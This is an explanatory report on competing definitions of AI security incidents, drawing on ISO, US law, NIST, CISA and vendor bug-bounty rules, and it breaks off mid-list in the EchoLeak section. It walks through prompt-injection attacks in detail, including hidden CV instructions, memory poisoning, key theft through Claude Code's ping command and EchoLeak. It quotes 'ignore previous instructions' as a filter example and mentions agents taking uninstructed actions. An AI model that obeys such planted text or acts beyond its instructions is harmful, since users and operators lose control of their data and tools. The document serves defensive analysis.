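# What counts as an AI security incident: access, execution, or influence over a model's reasoning

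## Background: incidents, vulnerabilities and how a language model takes instructions

An AI security incident is an event in which the security of an AI system fails or comes under threat. A company has to investigate and repair an incident, and sometimes report it to an authority, but security specialists disagree about what counts as one. Under the access definition, an incident is unauthorised access to a system, or unauthorised harm to its data or operation. Under the execution definition, an incident begins when someone uses an identity, credential, software tool or piece of code without authority. Under the influence definition, it begins earlier, when someone without authority steers how a model reasons or behaves, even if nobody has broken into anything.

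The disagreement arises because language models take instructions in ordinary prose, which can come from a stranger's email as easily as from the user. Explaining the older vocabulary first makes it easier to see why this causes problems for the older definitions.

### Events, attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents

An accountant's email account requires only a password, with no second check such as a code sent to her phone. That gap is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A thief commits an attack by buying the password and signing in with it. The mail server logs an event, a sign-in at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no staff. The security team investigates, finds that the thief has read the mailbox, and declares an incident.

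These terms do not always apply together. If the accountant had signed in herself while on holiday, the log line would look the same, but there would have been no attack. If the firm had required a phone code, the thief would have failed, and the attempt would count as an attack and an event but, on most readings, not an incident. The vulnerability existed before the thief tried to sign in and will remain until someone fixes it.

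ISO and IEC, two bodies that write international technical standards, draw much the same distinctions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management* (2023) defines an event as an occurrence that points to a possible breach of security or a failure of controls. An incident is one or more related and identified events that "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations". Under this definition, somebody has to notice the events, but the harm need not have happened yet.

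"Attack" is usually defined as in another standard, the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain access to it or use it without authority. Failed attempts therefore count as attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI agents.

These labels affect how quickly an organisation should respond. *Information Technology — Information Security Incident Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), which adopts the ISO/IEC text unchanged, asks organisations to resolve an incident within a defined time frame to avoid unacceptable damage. It treats delay as less serious for a vulnerability or an event that is not an incident.

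### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

"Security" also has a standard definition, the preservation of three properties of information. The final draft of the new ISO/IEC 27000, circulated in March 2026, states them as follows.

- Confidentiality: information is "not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes".
- Integrity: the "property of accuracy and completeness".
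- Availability: the property of being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity".

The wording matches the 2018 edition as reproduced in *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to report AI security incidents. The thief in the mailbox can violate confidentiality by reading the mail, integrity by changing the account number on an invoice, and availability by resetting the password so that the accountant cannot get in.

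Integrity is difficult to apply to AI. A stranger's sentence can change a model's answer while every file on the system, including the files that make up the model, remains accurate and complete. Under the ISO wording, one could argue either way about whether integrity has failed. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide by security practitioners, settles the question by defining security to include preventing unauthorised modification, and modification to include manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways.

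The new edition of ISO/IEC 27000 does not settle the wider vocabulary either. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems* (2026) appeared in July 2026 and is, according to its foreword, "no longer a terminology document". The final draft has no entry for attack, vulnerability or incident, so anyone who wants ISO/IEC 27000's definition of an attack has to cite an earlier edition, which ISO and IEC have cancelled.

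### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An AI agent is a system built on a language model. It pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents harder to hijack, describes the loop in which an agent runs. The agent starts with a user's request, a list of tools, and a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. At each turn, the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as run a search, send an email or execute code. The agent adds the tool's result to the context, which is all the text and data the model receives when it produces its next output, and the next turn begins. The context also includes documents the agent retrieves and notes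 from its memory, a store that can outlast a single conversation.

After ten turns, the context may hold the operator's rules, the user's wishes and a web page by an author unknown to both, all in one sequence. Developers wrap each part in tags that mark it as system, user or tool text, and they train models to rank the sources. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order: system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in third-party content. Third-party content may inform the task but cannot authorise a departure from it. The trust boundary separates sources whose instructions a system should obey from sources it should treat only as data. According to *LTBD* (2026), text from outside this boundary should remain "data rather than authority", even when it is phrased as an order.

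Nothing in the model enforces the labels. The tags are just more text, which the model has learned a tendency to respond to. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process every source, with no hard isolation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to slip database commands into web forms, and developers fixed this with a way of writing queries that prevents the database engine from ever running a form entry as a command. That kind of fix can't be applied to a language model, because underneath it only predicts the next token.

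Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak that habit is. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When run on planted commands, the classifiers assigned the text to the role whose style it imitated, whatever its actual tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate correlated with the measured confusion, rising from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

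Planted commands do not usually work. In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, simple ones succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. But training does not guarantee that a model will resist them. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that training a model to rank its sources reduces the risk without eliminating it.

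Designers cannot simply have the model ignore every outside instruction, because some are part of the task. *RAISED* gives the example of a tool result containing a request for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored the request could not finish the job. A rule based only on where the text came from will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and confused deputies

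Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, such as in a chat message that imitates the operator's rules. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will read it, in a document, a web page or a tool result. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve her for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

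A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its provider's rules, such as a ban on helping with drug synthesis. Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection: a user who imitates the system prompt to get a forbidden answer is doing both. But a user can also argue a model out of its rules without impersonating anyone, so Ye and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the broader category.

In older computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. David C thinks prompt injection is a form of this problem, except that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools the system can call. If a model can only score CVs, an injection can at worst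 produce bad scores. If the model is also connected to the recruiter's mailbox, the attacker could misuse that access too.

### One planted instruction, four stages

Suppose the recruiter does connect the assistant, so it can open applicants' files and send email. A candidate hides a different line in her CV, telling the assistant to send the other applicants' files to a given address. If nothing stops the attack, it proceeds as follows.

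1. Entry. The recruiter asks for a ranking of the week's CVs. The assistant opens the candidate's CV, and the hidden line joins the context alongside the recruiter's request.
2. Plan change. The model had been working towards a ranking. Its next steps now include collecting the other files and mailing them out. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. Tool call. The assistant calls the email tool with the files attached. It uses the recruiter's own account and valid credentials, so the mail server sees an ordinary message from an ordinary user.
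4. Harm. The files arrive, and a stranger has the applicants' addresses and work histories.

The attack can fail between any two of these steps. The model may ignore the line, a filter may block the tool call, or the address may not exist.

Under the influence definition, the incident starts when the plan changes, because an outsider is then steering the model. Under the execution definition, it starts at the tool call, when the assistant uses the recruiter's authority for something the recruiter never approved. Under the access definition, it most naturally starts at the harm, when confidentiality is clearly lost, though one could argue for the slightly earlier moment when the assistant opened the files for the candidate's purposes. The hidden order's entry into the assistant's context is already an attack in the 2018 sense, since it is an attempt. Whether it is also an incident depends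 on how broadly one reads "can harm" in the ISO/IEC definition, but such an order certainly can harm the firm when the assistant has a mailbox.

Researchers who study these attacks also draw the line in different places. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and counts success once the model follows the planted instruction in place of the user's task, which is the plan change. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts success only if the agent issues a call that the user's plan does not contain, or corrupts a value that the plan relies on. A model that strayed from the task but did neither would not meet that test. Bieringer and colleagues require an AI security incident to lead to a harm from a fixed list, which includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property.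 Yet their definition also covers systems whose security is only "potentially" affected, and they concede that it may need tightening.

Real cases don't have to pass through all four stages. In the original CV example, the model makes no tool call, so a test that looks for misused tools would find nothing. The harm follows directly from the changed output, because the model returns a false approval and the recruiter interviews the wrong person.

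Memory can also put a long delay between the stages. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, describes a false fact or instruction that an attacker plants once in an assistant's memory. The assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker, and there may be no malware or stolen credentials for conventional security tools to find. So far the technique appears mostly in research demonstrations. Such an incident could begin weeks earlier under the influence definition than under one that requires an improper tool call.

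The stage at which an attack counts as an incident determines whether there is anything to report and when the reporting period starts. If the mail server rejects the assistant's message because the address does not exist, the firm has had an incident under the execution and influence definitions, but under the access definition it has probably had only a failed attack, which it needs only to log.

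The choice of which event counts as the incident affects where someone looks to make the repair: the outside text that reaches the model, the permissions on its tools, or the exposed files. It also affects what evidence survives. A firm that starts keeping records only once harm occurs will know that the files left, but it may no longer have the CV whose instructions led the model to send them. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full inputs and outputs, and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

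## The first view: an incident is unauthorised access or loss of a system's security properties

The access definition has a head start over other definitions because US law already contains a version of it, which US agencies have adapted to AI. The US wording is broader than the label suggests, since it does not require anyone to have accessed anything.

### The US statute

Under *Definitions* (2024), section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, an incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information on an information system, or the system itself. The section is part of the federal law that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks.

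To jeopardise something is to put it at risk, so nothing has to be lost for an incident to occur under this wording. Once the recruiter's assistant from the background section has read the hidden line and is about to mail the applicants' files to a stranger, the files are in imminent jeopardy and the incident has already begun. The message that bounced because the address did not exist would probably count too, although a stricter access test would treat it as a failed attack. Congress chose a stricter test for the law on reporting by critical infrastructure firms, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, where a "cyber incident" excludes occurrences that put information or systems in imminent but not actual jeopardy. A firm can therefore have an incident under the broader wording that it does not have to report under that law.

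The phrase "without lawful authority" applies to the act of jeopardising, and the definition does not mention access. An employee who signs in properly and then deletes the accounts has jeopardised them without lawful authority, even though she was allowed to sign in. An administrator who takes a server down for repairs has authority to make it unavailable, so there is no incident. The lack of an access requirement matters for AI because an indirect prompt injection involves no break-in.

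Two related definitions in the U.S. Code also bear on AI. A "cybersecurity threat" excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A user who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing something its provider forbids may have done only that. The definition of an incident has no such exclusion, so anyone classifying the jailbreak still has to ask whether it put a system or its information at risk. The definition of "cyber threat indicators" includes technical details about methods of causing a user with legitimate access to defeat a security control unwittingly. That describes phishing and comes close to describing a confused deputy, except that the deceived party is a "user" rather than software. A separate entry covers any method of defeating a security control, so a planted instruction can qualify without treating the assistant as a user.

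Under the Homeland Security Acquisition Regulations' *Definitions*, which apply to contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, an incident can also be an actual or imminent breach of the law, or of an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use. The statute on federal agencies' own systems, 44 U.S.C. 3552, contains the same alternative. An organisation under these rules can therefore widen what counts as an incident by writing a policy. If its security policy forbids applicants' documents from directing the assistant, a hidden instruction that directs it is an incident even if no one can show a loss of integrity.

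### CISA's two wordings for AI

In June 2024 CISA ran an AI incident response exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Under the exercise's definition, quoted by SecurityWeek, an incident had to actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of any other system that the AI system enabled or created, or of information stored on any of these. It also had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention.

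CISA published a revised definition in January 2025, in the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other agencies. The new definition covers the same systems and information. CISA widened it by dropping the requirements of disruption and intervention, and narrowed it by adding "without lawful authority" from the statute.

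| Case | June 2024 wording | January 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder quietly copies the model's files, and the system runs as before | Probably not an incident, because nothing disrupts the system's behaviour | Incident |
| The operator installs a faulty update, and the assistant fails until someone reverses it | Incident | Probably not, because the operator had authority to install it |
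| Testers hired by the operator crash the assistant | Incident | Not an incident, if they stayed within their instructions |
| A hidden line makes the assistant approve the wrong candidate, and nobody notices | Doubtful, because nobody had to intervene | Incident, if integrity covers the system's behaviour |

The 2024 wording also had an internal problem. An occurrence could qualify by putting a system in imminent jeopardy, but it also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour. If the disruption must already have happened, an attack that defenders stop at the last moment meets the first condition but not the second, and the word "imminently" adds very little. CISA solved this by removing the second condition, but the definition now has no threshold of seriousness. It covers both a small risk to one unimportant file and the theft of a model.

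The added phrase matters most when somebody acts on their own system. It excludes maintenance, authorised testing and disclosure under a court order, all of which can make a system unavailable or reveal what it holds. It changes little for an outside attacker such as the candidate, who plainly has no authority to direct the recruiter's assistant.

### NIST's working definition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's guidance on responding to incidents, took up the playbook's wording at a workshop on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the workshop, proposed a category called "AI Cybersecurity Incidents" for cases in which an AI system is the object of an attack, alongside another for harm from misuse or malfunction. They gave the playbook's definition as the "working definition" of the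 cybersecurity category, with these examples:

- adversarial inputs, such as prompt injection;
- theft of a model;
- data poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from;
- model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about the training data from a finished model;
- compromise of the supply chain, including models, datasets and hardware;
- compromise of the infrastructure on which AI systems run.

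On the same day, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished the roles that AI can play in an incident. An incident in which AI is the victim or target meets the working definition. Nelson listed AI as a deceiver separately, for instance when it writes more convincing phishing messages for an attacker.

The mention of prompt injection is weak evidence that NIST's staff regard it as an attack on security properties, because a slide of examples does not establish that every prompt injection jeopardises one of the three properties, and the slides present the categories as proposals. The boundary between the categories is also unsettled. Raunak and Cihon put model theft under cybersecurity, but they put distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one) under misuse when the purpose is to produce an uncensored version. Distillation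 can be a way of stealing a model, so the same conduct could fall into either category.

NIST has not yet turned the working definition into formal guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency's workshop summary (Internal Report 8621) includes a plan to revise Special Publication 800-61, NIST's main guidance on incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and NIST is considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

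On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies contrast this with the statutory incident, in which a system or its information is the target. They do not count an action caused by prompt injection as a control incident, because an adversary instructed it.

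In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. The cybersecurity category could remove that blind spot by covering prompt injections, but it covers only those that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability. An injection that merely changes an answer could fall outside both categories if integrity does not cover answers.

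NIST could avoid the problem, depending on which of two definitions it uses in Part A. According to the National Law Review, the October document takes its statutory definition from 44 U.S.C. 3552, under which violating a security policy is enough to count as an incident. Under the working definition from May, a policy violation alone is not enough.

### Requiring harm as well

Bieringer and colleagues use the same three properties but also require harm. They extended the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is based on harms. In their version, one of the three properties must be "actually or potentially affected", and the event must be one that "leads to" a harm on their list. The list includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Including intellectual property brings in model theft, which might otherwise seem to harm only shareholders.

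"Potentially affected" and "leads to" can be read consistently. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, and investigators suspect that somebody tampered with its vision model but can't prove it. The harm is certain and the security failure is only possible, so the event satisfies both phrases.

Bieringer and colleagues, however, say that the word brings in vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A weakness that testers find and report has injured nobody and broken no law, so it may meet the first half of the definition but fails the second. They suggest that tightening the definition later might be desirable, but that would resolve the conflict only by excluding such findings. Including them would require a looser harm clause, such as "leads or could plausibly lead to". The OECD already uses a separate term,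 "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and adopting it would let people record near misses without calling them incidents.

The definition's purpose may explain the conflict. Bieringer and colleagues wanted a common format for sharing reports, and when they surveyed nine databases in June 2024, only one focused on AI security, with 32 incidents. Someone collecting reports when so few exist has good reason to include vulnerabilities and test results. But a security team deciding whether to start an emergency response needs to distinguish those from an attack in progress.

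### The case for the access definition

Organisations already have people and procedures for responding to this kind of incident. NIST's guidance on incident response goes back to 1991 in Nelson's timeline and was last revised in 2025. When the applicants' files leave the firm, the security team can declare an incident before it knows whether the cause was a stolen password, a faulty mail server or a hidden line in a CV. If AI incidents had a separate definition, the team might have to identify the cause first to know which definition applied, and the same loss could count as an incident under one definition but not the other.

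The three properties also cover most of the attacks on AI that researchers have catalogued. Bieringer and colleagues match them up as follows.

- In evasion, an attacker alters an input to change the model's output. This harms integrity.
- In poisoning, an attacker alters the training data. This harms integrity, or availability if the model becomes too poor to use.
- In model stealing, an attacker copies a model without its owner's consent. This harms confidentiality.
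- In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's replies to work out facts about its training data. This also harms confidentiality.

Membership inference is a useful case for defenders of the access definition. An attacker can carry it out by asking questions through an ordinary account, so it need not involve a break-in, but it still counts as an incident because the leak of private information is a loss of confidentiality.

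Another advantage is that an incident usually has an identifiable victim. When the files reach a stranger, the applicants have lost their privacy and the firm has lost control of its records, and both can say what they want repaired. It is harder to say who has been harmed when a model gives a slightly different recommendation than it otherwise would have. Requiring a risk to some person's information or system also keeps the number of incidents manageable. Ye and colleagues found that simple planted commands rarely worked, so a firm that treated every failed command as an incident would spend its time investigating text that had no effect. The US wording limits the number only partly, because "imminently jeopardizes" can apply to attempts that fail.

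Incidents are also easier to prove under this view, up to a point. An investigator can check a sign-in record, read a mail log or compare a file with its backup, while showing that a model's plan changed is harder. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents, and that a model can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce.

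The recruiter's mail log shows only an ordinary message from the recruiter's account, so an investigator can use it to prove that the files left, but not that the recruiter didn't send them. Ordinary logs are therefore good evidence that confidentiality was lost but poor evidence that the sender lacked authority, the element CISA added in 2025. ExecutiveGov lists "reasoning-layer telemetry", records of activity that conventional tools may not detect, among the workshop's technical priorities. An investigator applying the access definition to an agent may therefore need much the same records as one applying the influence definition.

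### When the answer changes and the files do not

The original CV example, in which a hidden line gets the candidate approved for interview, is the hardest test for this definition. The model sends no email and opens only the CV, and its own files are unchanged.

Some readers of the definition would call this a loss of integrity, and the OWASP AI Exchange's definition of security supports them. It covers "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", and it counts manipulated behaviour as modification. The U.S. Code's definition of "cybersecurity risk" uses all six of those words and adds "degradation", but nothing in section 650 resembles OWASP's sentence about behaviour. Bieringer and colleagues similarly say that evasion attacks harm integrity, since evasion works by altering an input to change an output.

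Others would say that nobody gained unauthorised access and nothing was corrupted. The firm asked for CVs, the candidate sent one, and the assistant opened it as intended. Every stored record remains accurate and complete, which is all that the ISO/IEC wording requires for integrity. The firm received a bad recommendation, and software produces those every day without anyone treating them as security incidents.

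The argument about access fails under the American wording, which makes jeopardy the test for an incident. The candidate's right to send a CV did not entitle her to jeopardise the firm's screening system.

The playbook's text favours the broader reading of integrity. CISA listed the AI system separately from the information stored on it, and listing the system would add nothing about integrity if the system's integrity meant only the accuracy of that information. NIST's use of prompt injection as an example also supports the broader reading, with the reservations already given. Even under the narrower reading, an incident will usually still occur, only later, because recruitment software will usually save the approval to the candidate's record. The firm then has a false entry in its stored data, put there through an instruction that the candidate had no authority to give.

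However, a candidate who exaggerates her experience or fills her CV with fashionable keywords can also change the model's answer in a way the recruiter doesn't want. If the broader reading counts any unwanted manipulation, every lie that misleads a model becomes a security incident. OWASP AI Exchange limits its definition to "unauthorized" modification, but gives no way to tell unauthorised influence on a model from ordinary persuasion. A reading of integrity this broad needs such a test, and the access definition does not supply one.

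Under the definition from Bieringer and colleagues, the same case depends instead on harm. Integrity was violated, since an outsider altered an input to change an output. But a wasted interview is not on the list of harms, so there was no incident unless, for example, a rejected candidate can show a breach of labour law.

They might have described the loss more easily as a loss of reliability, since a screening tool that follows instructions from applicants is clearly unreliable. Their general definition of security includes reliability, along with accountability and authenticity, but their definition of an incident leaves out all three.

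### Authorisation in computer-crime law

Criminal law might supply a definition of "unauthorised". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access.

The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a law-enforcement database for a licence plate in return for money. His department's policy forbade this, but he used his own valid credentials. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and his reasons did not matter. It described the question as whether the gates were up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular area within it.

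On that approach, the candidate who wants an interview looks safe from the provision on access, because the firm opened its application portal to her and she took no information out. The candidate who steals the other applicants' files is a harder case. She had no permission to see those files, but the assistant, using the recruiter's credentials, entered the place where the firm kept them, and she never did. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that leaving instructions for a program already inside a computer counts as accessing that computer. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney, examines how the statute applies to prompt injection and finds the answer uncertain.

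Another provision of the Act does not depend on access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A hidden line in a CV is information that the candidate transmits on purpose. Whether it causes damage depends on whether a manipulated answer impairs a system's integrity. Readers of the incident definition disagree on the same point, so the Act does not settle it.

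There is also good reason not to make the definition of an incident depend on criminal liability. Courts have to decide whether a particular person deserves punishment, so intent matters a great deal. The Court in *Van Buren* worried that a broad reading of the statute would criminalise everyday conduct, such as sending a personal email from a work computer against the employer's policy. Declaring an incident commits a firm to an investigation, and the firm can declare one without knowing who the attacker was or what they intended.

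The sergeant in *Van Buren* did not break the provision on access. But if the people running the database had discovered an officer selling licence-plate records, they would have had every reason to treat it as an incident, because the sale would have been a loss of confidentiality without lawful authority.

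## The second view: an incident is a compromise of identity or execution

Under the execution definition, an incident is the unauthorised use of an identity, credential, tool or piece of code. Anything that happens inside the model beforehand may help explain the incident but does not count as a security failure. Engineers who hold this view don't want security to depend on how a model responds to a hostile document.

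### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, makes the argument at length. For years, developers tried to train image classifiers to resist manipulated inputs, but attackers kept getting through. The same has happened with language models, and attackers haven't had to work much harder. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a program from an unknown source, by limiting what it can reach and checking its requests without trying to establish that it is harmless.

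An agent's action boundary consists of every interface through which it can read or change something protected, such as files, commands, network connections and saved memory. A user, administrator or developer sets a security policy that defines what may cross that boundary. A reference monitor, software outside the model, checks each request against the policy before the request runs. The guarantee depends on the policy, the monitor and the operating system working correctly, but not on the model.

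Suppose the recruiter's firm has a policy that the assistant may read CVs, write a ranking and send email only to the firm's own addresses. The candidate's hidden line changes the model's plan, and the model tries to email the other applicants' files to a stranger, but the monitor blocks it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, "a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation", so this would not count as an incident, even though an outsider was steering the assistant. The bounced message in the background section is different because the email tool had already run.

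Under the paper's test, a prohibited action counts as an incident whether an attacker induced it, the model made a mistake, or the model was pursuing an aim of its own.

As evidence, the paper analyses eleven real attacks and identifies the established security principles each violated. One involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping, a command that contacts another computer. Looking up that computer's address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly let ping run without approval. On the execution view, security failed when the lookup left the user's machine.

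In all eleven cases, information went somewhere it should not have. That supports the paper's claim that controls on actions would have helped. But the sample includes no case in which manipulation led only to a wrong answer, so it provides little evidence about that kind of manipulation.

### The NCSC's account of the confusable deputy

David C gives similar engineering advice in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre. He regards a language model as a deputy that attackers will always be able to confuse, so he wants the main protections to be deterministic, meaning ordinary software that limits the system's actions by fixed rules. He warns against relying on filters that search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the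 remaining risk.

He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. While the recruiter's assistant is reading a CV, it should be able to do only what the candidate could do, so it shouldn't be able to send mail as the recruiter.

This account only partly supports the execution definition. David C doesn't define an incident, and in his example of a prompt injection, a model approves a CV without misusing any tool. He describes a confused deputy as performing a function that benefits the attacker, and scoring a CV can be such a function. His argument is good evidence about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't show that security is intact until a tool runs.

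### What Microsoft and Google accept as a vulnerability

Vendors have to make this distinction whenever a researcher reports a manipulated model. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems in August 2023 to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss reports. An older Microsoft guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) still referred readers to it in March 2026. The details below describe the classification as it stood in November 2024.

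Microsoft counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injected instructions cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It rates an injection Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to Important. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

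Google set up a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It counts a problem as an AI flaw only if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists qualifying attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, extract a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment.

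Both outlets also report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but this can't apply to every prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, and both are prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense if it covers only injections that affect nothing but content, which would mean that Google, like Microsoft, judges a report by what the injection achieves.

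| Result of the manipulation | Microsoft's classification | Google's bounty |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtains another user's data | Critical, or Important if the user must click | In scope, up to $15,000 before any bonus |
| The assistant acts in another user's account | Critical, or Important if the user must click | In scope, up to $20,000 before any bonus |
| The attacker copies a confidential model | Critical | In scope |
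| Only the answer changes | Content-related issue | Content issue, outside the bounty |

Google has a practical reason for the division. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask users to report content problems through the feedback button in the product, because it records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need this information to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A content problem can still be serious, but a different team handles it.

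Persistent manipulation of an AI environment, such as planting a false memory, can count as a compromise of execution even if the attacker has not misused any tool yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts updates to stored state as actions, so the compromise can occur when the system saves the memory. A vendor can accept a report of a planted memory without treating every misleading sentence in a conversation as a security flaw.

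This distinction is harder to defend when a model's answer decides something. In Microsoft's classification, poisoning a model during training is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, even if the attacker steals no data and performs no privileged action. An injected instruction that changes the same decision is only a content-related issue. A candidate who corrupted the screening model's training data would have exploited a critical vulnerability, while one who got the same approval with a hidden line of text might not have exploited any vulnerability. Microsoft could defend the difference by arguing that poisoning can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas the hidden line affects one request. It could also rate the hidden line as Critical if the assistant records the approval itself, since that may be a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf.

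Google's 2023 reward criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, covered prompt injections into tools whose responses people use to make decisions that directly affect victims. An injection that manipulated a CV screening tool could have qualified. The categories reported for the 2025 programme include no equivalent, though Google does not present them as exhaustive.

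### What a flaw needs to get a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for a vulnerability. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it gives everyone who tracks or repairs a flaw a common way to refer to it. The CVE programme authorises software companies and other organisations to assign the numbers, and Microsoft assigns them for its own products.

The fourth edition of the programme's rules, which took effect in August 2024, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone could exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy. The organisation assigning the number needs reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, and the flaw must be public or due to become public. The rules forbid basing the decision on the type of technology alone, so an organisation cannot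 assign or refuse a number just because a flaw involves AI.

Nobody has to have exploited the flaw. A CVE number therefore records a vulnerability and doesn't establish that an incident has occurred.

Some AI flaws are easier to catalogue than others because each entry must describe a weakness in a product. A specific way for planted text to extract private data from a named assistant easily meets this requirement, but the general tendency of language models to follow planted text is hard to attribute to one product. Pustozerova and colleagues list several kinds of numbered flaws: EchoLeak and ShareLeak concern an agent's data, Reprompt concerns its context, and a flaw in GitHub Copilot concerns its tools. The programme doesn't settle the argument over manipulated answers, however, because its definition relies on the same disputed notion of integrity as the access definition.

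### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email, files and chats. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security demonstrated an attack that exploited it. They disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

1. What entered the context. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
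2. What authority the assistant held. Copilot could read whatever the recipient could read. It had no need to steal a password or exceed the recipient's permissions.
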